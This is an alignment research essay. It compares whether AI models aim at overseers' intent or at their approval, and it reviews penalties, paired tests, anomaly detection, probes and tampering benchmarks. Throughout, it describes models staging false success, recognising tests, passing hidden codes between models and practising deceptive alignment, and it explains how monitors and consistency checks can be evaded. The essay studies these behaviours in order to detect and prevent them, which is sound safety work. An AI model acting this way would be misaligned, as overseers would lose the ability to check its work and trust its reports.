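Suppose, using invented numbers, that it takes 40,000 bits to describe what the overseers want, 50,000 to describe how they form beliefs, 20,000 to translate the AI's concepts into theirs, and 1,000 to pick out what they will see. A direct translator then takes 20,000 bits to describe, and a human simulator takes 51,000.

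Intent would keep this advantage if a model had to build its goal from nothing. Aiming at intent would take 60,000 bits to specify what the overseers want and the translation, while aiming at approval would take 91,000 to specify what they want, how they form beliefs and what they will see.

But a capable assistant's world model already describes people, so neither goal has to repeat that description. Each goal adds only the length of its pointer and of anything else the world model doesn't supply. Suppose the pointer to intent takes 300 bits and the pointer to approval takes 250.

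| What the world model supplies | Cost of aiming at intent | Cost of aiming at approval | Cheaper goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 91,000 | Intent, by 31,000 bits |
| A model of people | 20,300 | 250 | Approval, by 20,050 bits |
| A model of people and the translation | 300 | 250 | Approval, by 50 bits |

The middle row describes a model that can predict the overseers' verdict on a drug trial but cannot readily tell which chemical changes they would count as damage. In the last row, the model already represents whether people get what they wanted, perhaps because this helps it predict who will complain. The 50-bit difference in that row could equally have the opposite sign. Even a 50-bit advantage for the intent hypothesis would not offset its penalty of about 114 bits from the 10 mistaken ratings in the earlier example.

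The main advantage of a complexity penalty therefore disappears even without the breaker's counterexample. A very large predictor would make things worse by lengthening the translation in the middle row.

A reporter can also reuse the predictor's model of people. In *A problem and three ideas* (2021), Christiano supposes that a world model takes a trillion bits, that answering honestly takes another 10,000, and that predicting human answers takes only another 1,000. A preference for simplicity then favours predicting human answers. The later ELK report sets this case aside, because a method that only stops a reporter from reusing the predictor's knowledge of people would still allow a reporter that builds its own model of them. For goals, reuse matters most, because a model can't aim at its overseers' intentions without some model of its overseers. A predictor of protein shapes, by contrast,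 may contain no model of people for its reporter to reuse.

Christiano also proposes a way to offset the description length that honest answering adds. This added length is redundant because it specifies how language relates to the world, which someone could work out from the world model's description of people who use that language. He suggests specifying language first and using it to shorten the description of people.

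Training would first fill in half of the world model and both ways of answering, which would take half a trillion bits plus 11,000. It would then fill in the other half, accepting only versions in which the two answers agree on the training questions. If people use language correctly in only one in 2<sup>10,000</sup> possible descriptions of them, this condition saves 10,000 bits. The total is a trillion bits plus 1,000, the same as for predicting people alone. Hubinger reports numerous problems with the proposal, and ways to patch some of them, in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* (2021).

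A similar method for goals would give the model both pointers and accept only world models in which the overseers' intentions and verdicts match in checkable cases. With the numbers in the last row of the table, the condition would have to save 300 bits for this method to break even. It might save that many, because people usually approve of getting what they wanted, and a world model has to learn this anyway. But the two pointers would then agree on every training case, so something else would still have to make training favour a model that chooses plans using the pointer to intent. To break the tie between reporters, Christiano suggests a more reliable labelling process that catches the mistakes of a simpler one. For goals, this would amount to approval by better-informed people.

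A computation penalty is more likely to work. Predicting the overseers' verdict takes little computation if they only glance at a database, but if they carry out a long audit with AI assistants, predicting it may take much more computation than checking whether the records survived. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), Christiano similarly hopes that other machine-learning systems could take part in training and make the process too complex to predict easily.

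Suppose that, for each plan, checking the work takes 5 units of computation, predicting a glance takes 1, and predicting an audit takes 50. The penalty then favours a model that aims at approval if overseers only glance at the work, and one that aims at intent if they audit it. But a model that aims at approval may not need to predict the whole audit. If honest work always passes, the model can check the work for 5 units, and consider staging only when it finds, with little computation, an argument that staging would also pass. Its penalty would be only slightly higher than if it aimed at intent.

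### Intentions before the plan and verdicts after it

Timing seems to help more with goals than with reporters. Overseers form their intention before the model starts planning and reach their verdict after it has finished. A goal that refers to the verdict therefore depends on one of the last things the model predicts, while a goal that refers to the intention depends only on that intention, which is known from the start, and on the result of the work, which comes before the verdict.

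Suppose Bob asks a model for a tidy database, the work has ten stages, and a penalty on late variables adds one unit for each stage the model has to predict. By stage 8, the model can tell whether the right records will survive, but Bob's verdict depends on the result he sees at the last stage. The penalty is therefore 8 units for aiming at Bob's intent and 10 for aiming at his approval.

The competent robber has a counterpart here. In some tasks, the model may write Bob's summary at stage 2, before doing the work. If Bob always trusts the summary, it determines his verdict then. A model could stop predicting as soon as it finds an argument either that the work will be done or that Bob will approve. If one training task in five has an early summary, this rule uses 6.8 units on average, compared with 8 for checking the work every time. The model never loses a good rating by following the rule,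 as long as it does the work in all these tasks.

So the counterexample still holds, and it is more serious for goals. The SmartVault's reporter has to deal with the competent robber only if his plan is among those it judges, but a model that chooses its own plans can pick ones that determine the verdict early. These plans are also the easiest to evaluate, so the penalty could teach the model to try them first.

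The order of events does help against plan D, as a note written in advance does, because changing the overseers' minds doesn't change what they wanted before the plan began. Developers could make it a general rule that the goal may refer to the overseers' earlier intentions and to the resulting state of the world, but not to the overseers' later beliefs. This would rule out a goal that refers explicitly to approval, but not one that refers to something that reliably produces approval, such as a reassuring summary on Bob's desk. To apply the rule, developers would also need to know which of the model's variables represent beliefs.

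The Alignment Research Center describes a contest proposal that hides the observations instead. Another model compresses the predictor's state, keeping enough to answer questions but too little to reconstruct the video. In the counterexample, the compressor simulates a human watching the video and stores only what that person would conclude. The Center doesn't know whether this is computationally feasible, and thinks the proposal makes a bad reporter's job harder.

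The same compression could keep the part of a model that evaluates plans from knowing what the overseers will see. Unlike hiding the overseers altogether, this would leave their intentions available. But if the compressor simulates a human, even a model that aims at intent will judge plans using false information. Many tasks also depend on what people see. For example, a model can't write Bob a clear report if it doesn't know what will be on the page.

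The penalty for working with many predictors has little effect on goals. It applies to the human simulator, which works with many predictors because it only needs the video. But a pointer to approval, like a pointer to intent, refers to a specific part of one world model, and either would stop working if that world model were rearranged. The penalty would affect only a goal that included its own simulation of people watching the video, and a model that already predicts people's verdicts doesn't need that extra simulation.

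### Hiding information about people

The extreme form of penalising simulation is to keep a model from learning anything about people. *Thoughts on Human Models*, an article published by the AI safety research institute MIRI, discusses the problems with AI systems that model humans, but acknowledges that avoiding human models seems difficult.

In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Christiano considers withholding information about people from an AI as a way to get honest answers. The AI would then have no model of humans to reuse. But people's artefacts reveal how they think. The layout of a building, for example, shows which activities its designers thought of as separate. An AI could use such clues to predict human answers, while an honest policy might not benefit from them. Training could then produce a policy somewhere between honesty and simulation.

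Even if developers hide information, a reporter could learn simulation in another way, by drawing conclusions from observations itself, as the idealised human in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* does. Christiano argues that the training questions and answers contain enough information to infer the human's world model. Developers can't hide those questions and answers without giving up the training.

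He also worries about relying on "security through obscurity", where safety depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system. He would prefer a method that works even if the AI understands people and its own training well, though he might return to hiding information if other approaches failed.

Calvin McCarter's "mind-blindness" proposal, a contest entry, tries to keep the reporter from using the predictor's knowledge without changing that knowledge. Developers train a separate model to predict what people will believe, and a detector to infer that model's internal activity from the reporter's. They then train the reporter to answer correctly while making the detector fail. McCarter argues that a reporter can easily keep its answers from revealing what it knows, but would find it harder to simulate a human without this showing in its internal activity.

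The Alignment Research Center's counterexample to proposals of this kind is a deliberately obfuscated simulator. It computes what a human would say, but the computation is so scrambled that no detector can use its internal activity. If simulation is much simpler than translation, even a scrambled simulator may be simpler than a translator. This is a worst-case argument, and it doesn't show that ordinary training would find such a simulator.

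If hiding did work, it could suit a reporter that answers questions about diamonds or proteins, because the facts it reports don't depend on what anyone thinks. But a model that knows nothing about the overseers can't refer to their intentions, so its goal couldn't be a pointer to intent. Training would have to produce another goal that earned good ratings, such as a fixed preference for databases without duplicates. A fixed preference may be enough for guarding a diamond, but it wouldn't lead the model to spare the backups that Bob forgot to mention, or to stop when he changes his mind.

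Developers might try to hide only how people form beliefs and let the model learn what people want. The two are hard to separate because people's actions depend on both. If Bob deletes a folder, he may have wanted to get rid of its contents or believed it was empty. The model can't tell which without some idea of what he believed. To serve his intentions, it may also have to notice his errors, for instance when he approves a deletion because he mistakenly thinks the backups are complete.

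Mind-blindness has a similar problem. Suppose overseers can check 95% of training tasks, and in those tasks their verdicts match how well the result fits their intentions. A detector that could read this degree of fit from the model would predict at least 95% of the verdicts, even if the model aimed at what the overseers intended. Penalising the model when the detector succeeds would push it away from aiming at either intent or approval, and towards a goal that has less to do with the overseers.

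The Alignment Research Center recognises that predicting people needs to be separated from reporting well, and suggests testing predictions where people are uncertain. Applied to a model's goals, this test would avoid penalising a model merely because people's intentions and verdicts match in easy cases. However, a model that serves people's intentions has good reason to know when they are uncertain, because that is when it should explain something or ask a question.

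### Whether intent is the more natural concept

The comparison of description lengths left open which pointer is shorter. Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) gives a reason for optimism. A detailed physical simulation of a forest contains all the information about its trees, but finding the trees in it takes work. Neural networks trained to predict things often represent "tree" much more simply, for instance by the activity of a single neuron. Wentworth thinks this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that summarises whatever information about a thing is relevant far away from it. The position of each molecule in a tree makes no difference to someone across the field, so a system with limited resources keeps the summary and drops the rest.

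He expects human values to work in a similar way and gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict the world will represent them simply. Further training on what people want could then use this representation. Even if the ratings were only a rough guide to human values, those values might still be the simplest concept that fitted the ratings.

If he is right, the complexity penalty could be useful after all. Suppose the figures in the last row of the table were swapped, so that intent takes 250 bits and approval takes 300. Training with the penalty would then favour intent, unless the ratings favoured approval by enough to outweigh the 50-bit difference.

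Wentworth worries that a system will learn to model how people produced the ratings, because doing so can improve its score. The data must be good enough to lead the system to human values without letting it work out the details of the rating process. Wentworth warns that such data may not exist.

In the example, a yes-or-no rating provides at most one bit of information, so an idealised learner needs at least 250 ratings to identify a 250-bit pointer. If one rating in 1,000 is a mistake that the approval hypothesis predicts, the intent hypothesis loses about 11.4 bits in total for each mistake, and its 50-bit advantage is gone after about 4,400 ratings. The window therefore runs from 250 ratings to about 4,400, and training on a million would go far beyond it. If approval has the shorter pointer, there is no window.

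Only mistakes that follow a pattern, such as being fooled by a good-looking result, count towards this limit. Random mistakes make either goal harder to learn but don't favour approval.

It is also unclear whether Wentworth's argument distinguishes intent from approval, because a verdict is a good summary of what matters far away. People deciding whether to buy a product or promote its designer may know only how others judged it. Human writing also describes the verdicts of many people, including customers, teachers and reviewers, so a model may have several concepts of approval. The ratings only have to match one of them better than they match intent.

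Wentworth gives this kind of training a 10–20% chance of producing an aligned system, even if the system has a simple representation of human values. His overall estimate is about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. If developers can try again when something goes wrong, he expects the main failure to be that they end up with a system optimised to look as if it works. The same could happen with penalties if developers try several strengths for each penalty and keep the model whose work looks best to them, because they would again be selecting for approval.

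## Checking answers for consistency and asking why they are approved

The penalties discussed so far apply to a reporter's answers one at a time. A human simulator can answer each question convincingly, but its answers may be inconsistent with each other. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider comparing answers across many inputs, and also ask why a reporter's answers are consistent. They propose both ideas only for reporters, so extending them to goals is again an inference.

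### Answers that don't fit together

Suppose two nearly identical plans for the vault both tamper with the camera, but only one leaves a visible trace. A direct translator reports tampering in both cases, while a human simulator reports it only where a person could see it. Overseers who compare the simulator's two answers may become suspicious, even though each answer looks reasonable on its own.

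Other inconsistencies show up only in statistics. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them. Under most plans, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera, so the diamond looks safe about 2% of the time. But some plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which can be a first step towards corrupting the camera. The predictor has learned this and puts the chance of tampering at 49% for these plans. People notice the memory accesses but don't see why they matter, so they still put it at 1%.

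With these plans, the diamond looks safe in about half of the predicted videos. A person can't tell from such a video whether the vault stopped the robber or tampered with the camera, so the human simulator gives each explanation a 25% chance overall. It almost never reports both together, because either one is enough to explain the video. If the two were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. The direct translator gives tampering a 49% chance, a successful defence 1% and both together about 0.5%, which is consistent with independence. Penalising the negative correlation between the simulator's two answers would therefore favour the translator.

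A reporter can avoid this penalty by learning to look consistent. It starts from the human simulator's answers, searches for correlations that overseers would find suspicious, and adjusts its answers to cancel them. The right adjustments depend on where people's expectations are wrong, and finding that out could require running the predictor many times. But a model only twice the size of the human one might reveal enough of these errors. If the predictor is 10<sup>12</sup> times the size of the human model, cheating still takes far less computation than translating.

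Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some way to cheat, since otherwise the checks could establish the truth without any preference for simple explanations. They are less sure that cheating is always easy, and think it quite possible that some consistency check gives direct translation a large advantage.

### Tasks that differ only in what overseers can detect

To test a model's goals, overseers could compare its choices in pairs of tasks that differ only in whether anyone could detect a failure. Suppose Bob asks a model to tidy two similar databases. Staff will check every record in the first, but nobody will look beyond the summary of the second. A model that aims at intent chooses plan A, the honest attempt, for both. A model that aims at approval chooses plan A for the first database but plan B, the staged success, for the second.

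Someone still has to find out what the model did to the second database. Bob can again plant records in it and keep a list of them, but this works only if the model believes nobody will check.

The chance of detecting staging must also differ enough between the two tasks. If overseers would expose staging with probability 60% in one task and 20% in the other, plan B's expected approval is 0.40 in the first and 0.79 in the second. Plan A's is 0.90 in both, so the model chooses plan A both times, whichever pointer it has. Overseers could instead lower the chance of detection in small steps and look for a sudden change in the model's choice. A model that aims at approval would switch to plan B when the chance fell below about 9%, the threshold from the example of AI assistants, even though the work is the same.

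Sam Marks's entry in the Alignment Research Center's contest looks for a similar jump in a reporter's answers. A robber takes one second to put up a screen in front of the camera, then half a second, and so on, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of video. A direct translator gives similar answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, but a human simulator switches to reporting that the diamond is safe on the tenth.

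To penalise such jumps, developers need to measure how much the world has changed, and the obvious way is to measure how much the predictor's internal state has changed. The Center's counterexample is again a predictor that stores its beliefs as sentences. Adding the word "not" to a sentence barely changes the predictor's state, but the new sentence describes a very different world. Paired tasks avoid this problem because overseers change the task themselves and don't have to measure changes inside the model.

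It is worrying if a model does worse work when nobody can tell, but a difference in behaviour isn't always a bad sign. If nobody else will check the database, a model that aims at Bob's intent has a reason to check its own work more carefully.

Some pairs of tasks can be informative without giving the model a chance to deceive anyone. For example, both tasks could offer the quiet plan from earlier, which usually works but is underrated because overseers see so little of it. Overseers could receive a full record of the plan in one task and almost nothing in the other. A model that aims at approval would choose the quiet plan only when overseers get the record. This evidence is weaker, because Bob may want work that he can check, and a model that serves his intentions might also choose the visible plan when he would see little of the quiet one.

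A more serious limitation is that the model may recognise the test. Suppose it assigns probability *r* to Bob having a secret list of planted records and rating the work by that list. The threshold is again 9%, so the model will stage success only if *r* is below 9%. If *r* is 20%, it does honest work on both databases and gets the same results as a model that aims at intent. It can still choose plan B later, in a task that is clearly not a test. Penalising models that fail the paired tasks may therefore teach them to recognise tests.

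A contest entry by Abram Demski has the same weakness. In his proposal, overseers pick one of the reporter's answers, make the smallest change to the predictor's state that reverses it, and rerun the rest of the prediction. They then check whether the reporter's other answers are consistent with the reversed one.

In the Center's counterexample, the reporter uses one part of the predictor's computation as a signal. When the signal looks normal, the reporter simulates a human watching the video. When someone has changed the signal, the reporter treats the change as a coded description of the imagined case and simulates a human answering questions about that case. Altering the signal is then the smallest change that reverses an answer, and the reporter passes every check.

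Secret checks can still improve behaviour. Suppose Bob checks a random tenth of real tasks, and the model can't tell which ones. That rate is just above the threshold, so the model does honest work whichever pointer it has. But as with AI assistants, harder tasks need more checks, and the model's goal stays the same.

### Answers that vary and answers that help

The contest proposal to reward answers that vary with the predictor's state fails because a reporter can use that state as a source of random numbers. Applied to goals, the proposal would reward a model whose plans depend on facts that overseers can't see. A model that aims at intent does make such plans. For example, it keeps two similar records if it knows that they describe different customers.

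But a model that aims at approval also uses hidden facts, because they determine which kinds of staging will work. If it knows that the auditors' software skips archived records, it can leave those in a mess. It doesn't even need a source of random numbers to meet the requirement, so the reward doesn't favor intent.

Another group of contest entries proposes training a second AI to use the reporter's answers. For example, the second AI might have to guess the predictor's internal state, and the reporter earns a reward if its answers help. A random story that fits the video should help little, at least if the second AI has limited computation.

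In the Center's first counterexample, the reporter uses its answers as a hidden code. It can pass on information through their wording or through arbitrary answers to questions that people are unsure about. Entrants tried to prevent this by removing differences in wording, restricting the possible answers, and requiring answers to be consistent with each other.

The Center then described a code that uses details the other answers leave open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers can avoid irrelevant questions like that one. But if people can't rule out tampering, the other answers also leave open whether it happened, so the reporter might use its answer about tampering as part of the code.

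A similar idea is more useful for goals, because another AI can depend on the work itself. Suppose a second model uses the tidied database to answer customers' enquiries, and overseers reward the first model when the second answers them well. If the first model has deleted records, the second will fail on enquiries about them, even if Bob never notices that the records are missing.

A hidden code between the two models could still undermine this check. The first model might move the deleted data to a file that only the second model reads, so that enquiries go well but staff can't find the records. Someone also has to judge how well the enquiries are handled, and if customers do so, the first model may come to aim at their approval. Making other systems depend on the work allows some otherwise uncheckable cases to be checked, but it misses damage that never shows up when the work is used.

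### Reasons for being consistent

Two reporters can pass the same consistency check for different reasons. People expect a diamond that is in the room after 10 minutes to still be there after 11. In a simple predictor, one neuron might represent the diamond's presence at 10 minutes and another its presence at 11, with a strong connection between them. A direct translator's answers are consistent because they reflect this connection, while a human simulator's are consistent because it searches for a story that fits both the video and what people expect.

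Christiano and colleagues suggest searching for a reporter together with the reason for its consistency, meaning roughly a way to verify that its answers fit together. Running the whole model on many inputs would verify this, but the connection between the two neurons gives a much shorter explanation.

Training could favour reporters with simple reasons, or with reasons that depend on the predictor rather than the reporter. It could also treat consistency as evidence that the reporter has matched human concepts to the right parts of the predictor. But a reporter that searches for consistent stories would also give consistent answers, so their consistency is little evidence of a correct match.

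This was probably the approach that excited Christiano and colleagues most in 2021, although they had no good definition of a reason. The equivalent for goals would be to ask why a model chose plan A. A model that aims at intent chooses it because the work will probably get done, while one that aims at approval chooses it because the overseers will probably approve. Researchers who could trace these reasons would know which pointer the model has, but they would first need to find its representations of intent and approval.

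### Approval by an unfamiliar route

Mechanistic anomaly detection avoids that requirement by checking whether a familiar result came about in an unfamiliar way. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the method, which had become the Center's main approach to ELK by late 2022.

Researchers start with cases in which the diamond appears on camera and nobody has tampered with anything. They look for an explanation of how the predictor's internal computation leads it to predict a diamond. For example, the predictor may model light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. When a new plan also leads to a picture of a diamond, they check whether the same explanation applies. If a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames, the picture stays the same because the robber copied the original, so the usual explanation fails.

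More generally, let *f*(*x*) be a number that describes the model's output on input *x*, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear. For a new input *x*\*, the method asks how much of

*f*(*x*\*) − the average of *f* over the clean cases

the usual reasons account for. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. This method looks for unusual processing, which can occur even when the input is unremarkable.

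The application to goals is close to the Center's own motivation. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, introduces the work with a robot arm that was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only seemed to grasp it. To apply the method to the database, let *f* be the verdict that the model predicts for a plan. In clean cases, the model predicts a top mark because the records will survive and Bob's checks will find them. If a new plan would earn the same mark through a false summary, the method should flag it. Overseers need only a set of cases in which top marks came from work that Bob wanted. They don't have to define what he wants or find it inside the model.

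Researchers need to choose carefully what to explain. If they ask why the model chose a plan, the answer may be that it expected approval, which is true of both honest and staged work. They have to ask why it expected approval. Even this may not distinguish the two, since the model may have considered staging in every case where its work was honest and rejected it because someone would check. Its calculations about staging would then be part of its normal processing, and a coarse explanation would treat them as normal.

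The Center hopes the method can also detect deceptive alignment. In its example, a model gives accurate predictions during training to survive, then false ones afterwards to help a robot rebellion. The model's answers vary during training because its beliefs about the world vary, but later because its strategy does. A similar difference might reveal a model that switches from honest work to staging, if the explanation is detailed enough to separate the two sources of variation.

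But some effects of aiming at approval don't involve gaining it in an unusual way. A model that chooses the more visible plan A over the quiet plan earns its approval through honest work, so nothing looks abnormal. The method also won't flag a confident tone that sways overseers if such a tone regularly swayed them in the clean cases.

### Deciding which routes are normal

Real results have many causes, and even a carefully prepared set of cases may contain some bad cases. The Center's rule uses a number ε, chosen to be larger than the total share of results produced by bad routes. Any set of routes that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the results counts as "plausibly good". For a new case, the method finds the plausibly good set that explains the least of the case, and flags the case if that set leaves it unexplained.

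Suppose that top marks for tidying databases come about in four ways, with these invented shares:

| Route to a top mark | Share | Flagged if ε is 0.05% | Flagged if ε is 0.2% | Flagged if ε is 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records survive, and auditors check a sample | 80% | No | No | No |
| Records survive, and Bob trusts an accurate summary | 19.5% | No | No | No |
| Model damages records, then restores them from a backup | 0.4% | No | No | Yes |
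| Model damages records, and Bob trusts a false summary | 0.1% | No | Yes | Yes |

The method misses the false summary if ε is too small and also flags the harmless restoration if ε is too large. For the method to work, staging has to be rarer than the honest routes that overseers want to allow. In the earlier example of a more capable model, staging succeeded in 2,000 of 10,000 tasks. If staging were that common in the supposedly clean cases, ε would have to exceed 20%, and the method would flag every honest route with a share below 20%.

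The rule also depends on how finely an explanation can be divided. A set of routes has to leave out whole mechanisms, because if it could leave out individual cases, it could always omit the new one, and the method would flag everything.

The Center regards false alarms about new and better approaches as a more severe problem. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the clean cases, the method may flag a clever defence against a robber as well as tampering. It could also flag a new way of repairing databases. An AI restricted to familiar approaches might still do some work better than people can, but, like an AI that sticks to well-rated plans, it would give up many new solutions.

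A possible remedy is to use two sensors, such as a camera trained on the diamond and a pressure plate beneath it. Whether the night was quiet or a clever defence protected the diamond, both readings are normal because the diamond is safe, but tampering has to affect each sensor separately. The method can therefore look for the first cause that the two readings share and accept any case in which both readings depend on that shared cause. The Center considered this plausible but set it aside until it had a better account of explanations.

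For the database, the two readings could be Bob's verdict and the number of customer complaints. Honest work improves both by preserving the records, whatever method the model uses. However, the test works only if the readings depend on the records in separate ways. If Bob and the customers all relied on the same summary in the clean cases, both readings would already depend on that summary, and a false summary would pass the test. Overseers therefore need sources of approval that don't all depend on a single document or conversation.

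### Tests on staged measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, tested whether a model's internal knowledge can separate real successes from staged ones. They built four sets of texts, each with several imperfect measurements of whether an event happened. In the trusted examples, every measurement was correct. Some of the others were staged successes, where every measurement was positive but the event hadn't happened. The detectors' training data didn't show which examples were staged.

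| Dataset | What a staged success looks like | Training examples | Staged share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Code removes a diamond from a list but passes all three checks | 25,000 | 8% | Four techniques beat simple methods |
| Generated stories | An AI misses a profit target but would fool an auditor | 3,825 | 13% | The best technique beat simple methods but was far from perfect |
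| Text properties | Unrelated edits imitate the effects of a condition the text doesn't meet | 5,313 | 2% | The best technique clearly beat simple methods |
| Function correctness | A wrong program passes all its tests | 113,560 | 4.5% | No technique did much better than simple methods |

Roger and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random real success above a random staged one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. For comparison, they also trained a detector on the true labels. The best techniques scored clearly below this detector on three of the four datasets, but Roger and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how close they came on the fourth, the diamond dataset.

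The technique that worked best on the stories trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to recognise cases where the measurements disagreed, which suggests that someone tampered with some measurements but not others. It then looked for similar activity in cases where every measurement was positive. For goals, the counterpart would be to learn from failed attempts to stage success. This should work while a model is clumsy, but a model that stages success well leaves fewer failures to learn from. Roger and colleagues consider two of the datasets, text properties and function correctness, much less realistic because they contain no failed attempts that leave strong evidence.

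Classifiers trained only on trusted examples did badly on the stories, and some scored well below 0.5, which means they tended to rank staged successes above real ones. The programming result is also discouraging, because a wrong program that passes its tests is the closest of the four to a problem developers already face. But the models in that test had trouble predicting the measurements, which Roger and colleagues think was the main reason for the poor detection.

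These models classified fixed texts. They didn't have to stage anything, and nobody trained them to get past the detector. A model that searches for plans would look for the kinds of staging that the detector misses.

### Where anomaly detection stands

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested a wide range of detectors on models trained to answer correctly for some named characters and to follow a faulty rule for others. They fitted the detectors to easy questions with correct answers, then tested them on hard questions with new names. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUROC across detectors was 0.93 for addition and 0.97 for squaring numbers, but only 0.53 for judging the sentiment of a text. No detector worked well on every model and task.

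One result is encouraging for detecting staged approval, where honest and staged work earn the same mark. Faulty rules sometimes give the right answer, so a detector can't always rely on the output. On the other model, Mistral 7B, one detector scored 0.84 when the two ways of answering gave the same answer and 0.81 when they gave different ones, so it could often recognise an unusual process even when the answer looked ordinary.

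But detectors can respond to superficial differences. An earlier version of the data used only two names, so a detector could separate the cases by name alone. Adding more names made detection harder on most tasks. A detector for staged approval might similarly react to an unusual task and fail to notice when approval was obtained in an unusual way.

It is hard to decide what counts as a mechanism. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), current methods for breaking a network into parts can show which learned features are active, but not which mechanisms are. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) proposes comparing cases through influence functions, which could also help overseers find unusually influential ratings. A new output that depends on the model's parameters differently from a trusted set of outputs may come from a different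 mechanism. When this method is applied to goals, it is uncertain whether staged work would look different enough from honest work, since a model that aims at approval may use many of the same parameters to plan both.

The Alignment Research Center now concentrates on understanding why models perform well in training, and on estimating from a model's internal structure how often it would behave catastrophically. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the Center's work, lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan and describes it as "mostly on the back burner". Nobody has yet turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and the researcher can't explain how it would work, although many colleagues remain optimistic.

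The same account treats the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as a real technical problem. According to the account, the Center's tools, if they work at all, could probably train a model to do either, but the Center has not worked out how and probably won't be able to test such techniques for years.

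## Looking inside models for truth and for the overseer's belief

Researchers already have a simpler way to look inside a model, the probe. It is a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input and predicts something about the text the model is processing, such as whether a statement is true.

As a language model reads a statement, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. In Llama 3.3 70B, each list has 8,192 numbers. To build a probe, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, record the activations at one layer, and fit a weight to each number. The probe then computes

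probability of "true" = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and statements whose activations lie further along that direction get higher probabilities. Training the probe adjusts *w* and *b* but leaves the model unchanged.

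A probe acts as a reporter for a single question. Friedl and colleagues proved that training strategies that depend only on an agent's behaviour can't guarantee honesty. Their proof doesn't rule out probes, and they name feedback from interpretability tools as future work. But a probe's labels still come from people, so training the probe may find a direction that tracks what people will believe instead of what is true.

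### A truth direction without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduces contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The method turns each question, such as "Are cats mammals?", into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then looks for a probe that minimises the average of

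(*p*<sub>yes</sub> − (1 − *p*<sub>no</sub>))² + min(*p*<sub>yes</sub>, *p*<sub>no</sub>)²

where *p*<sub>yes</sub> and *p*<sub>no</sub> are the probabilities the probe gives to the two texts. The term on the left is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The term on the right penalises a probe that avoids commitment. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 cost 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 are perfectly consistent but cost 0.25. The loss doesn't settle which end of the direction means "true", so the researchers tried both and kept the more accurate one.

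Across five models and ten datasets, these probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. A test with misleading prompts is more relevant to ELK because it shows whether a probe can still find the right answer when the model gives more wrong ones. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

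A probe trained without labels has no mistaken ratings to copy, but it may still learn something other than truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that truth is not the only thing with the required consistency. For any yes-or-no property of a question, both terms of the loss are zero if *p*<sub>yes</sub> is 1 and *p*<sub>no</sub> is 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. A real probe can only come close to 0 and 1. The property could be whether the answer is yes, or whether the question contains an even number of letters.

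The property the search finds could also be whether the overseers would say yes. People who believe a statement usually disbelieve its negation, so their opinions have the same consistency as the truth. The result then depends on which property stands out most in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues showed this with film reviews. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, and the probes often learned to tell these words apart, while their accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to chance. When the prompt instead included a randomly chosen opinion of the review from a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice always misclassifying texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, nearly half of the probes from contrast-consistent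 search gave her wrong answer. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

Farquhar and colleagues note that, in the film reviews, the probe may only have detected whether the word for Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the text. This simpler explanation works less well for the texts about companies, where Alice had not yet given an opinion on the text in question.

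Burns suggested that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and identify the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict text from the internet. For systems that aim at approval, the length of the list matters less than how to tell the model's own beliefs from its representation of the overseers' beliefs. Overseers would need cases where they know that their own belief, or a colleague's, was wrong. The planted records in the database could supply some.

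### Models trained to be wrong for Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models that can give the right answer but have learned to give a wrong one in some contexts. They wrote 12 sets of yes-or-no questions and trained each model on one set. Each model learned to answer correctly if the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt, and to follow a faulty rule if "Bob" appeared. For example, when the prompt contains "Bob", the model trained on addition accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, and the model trained on cities answers that a city is its region's capital if it is the region's largest.

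The 96 "quirky" models were made from eight base models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. They are small and old by current standards, but the experiment is still a useful model of the problem. When a quirky model answers for Bob, it resembles the human simulator because it gives his mistaken answer even though it can work out the right one.

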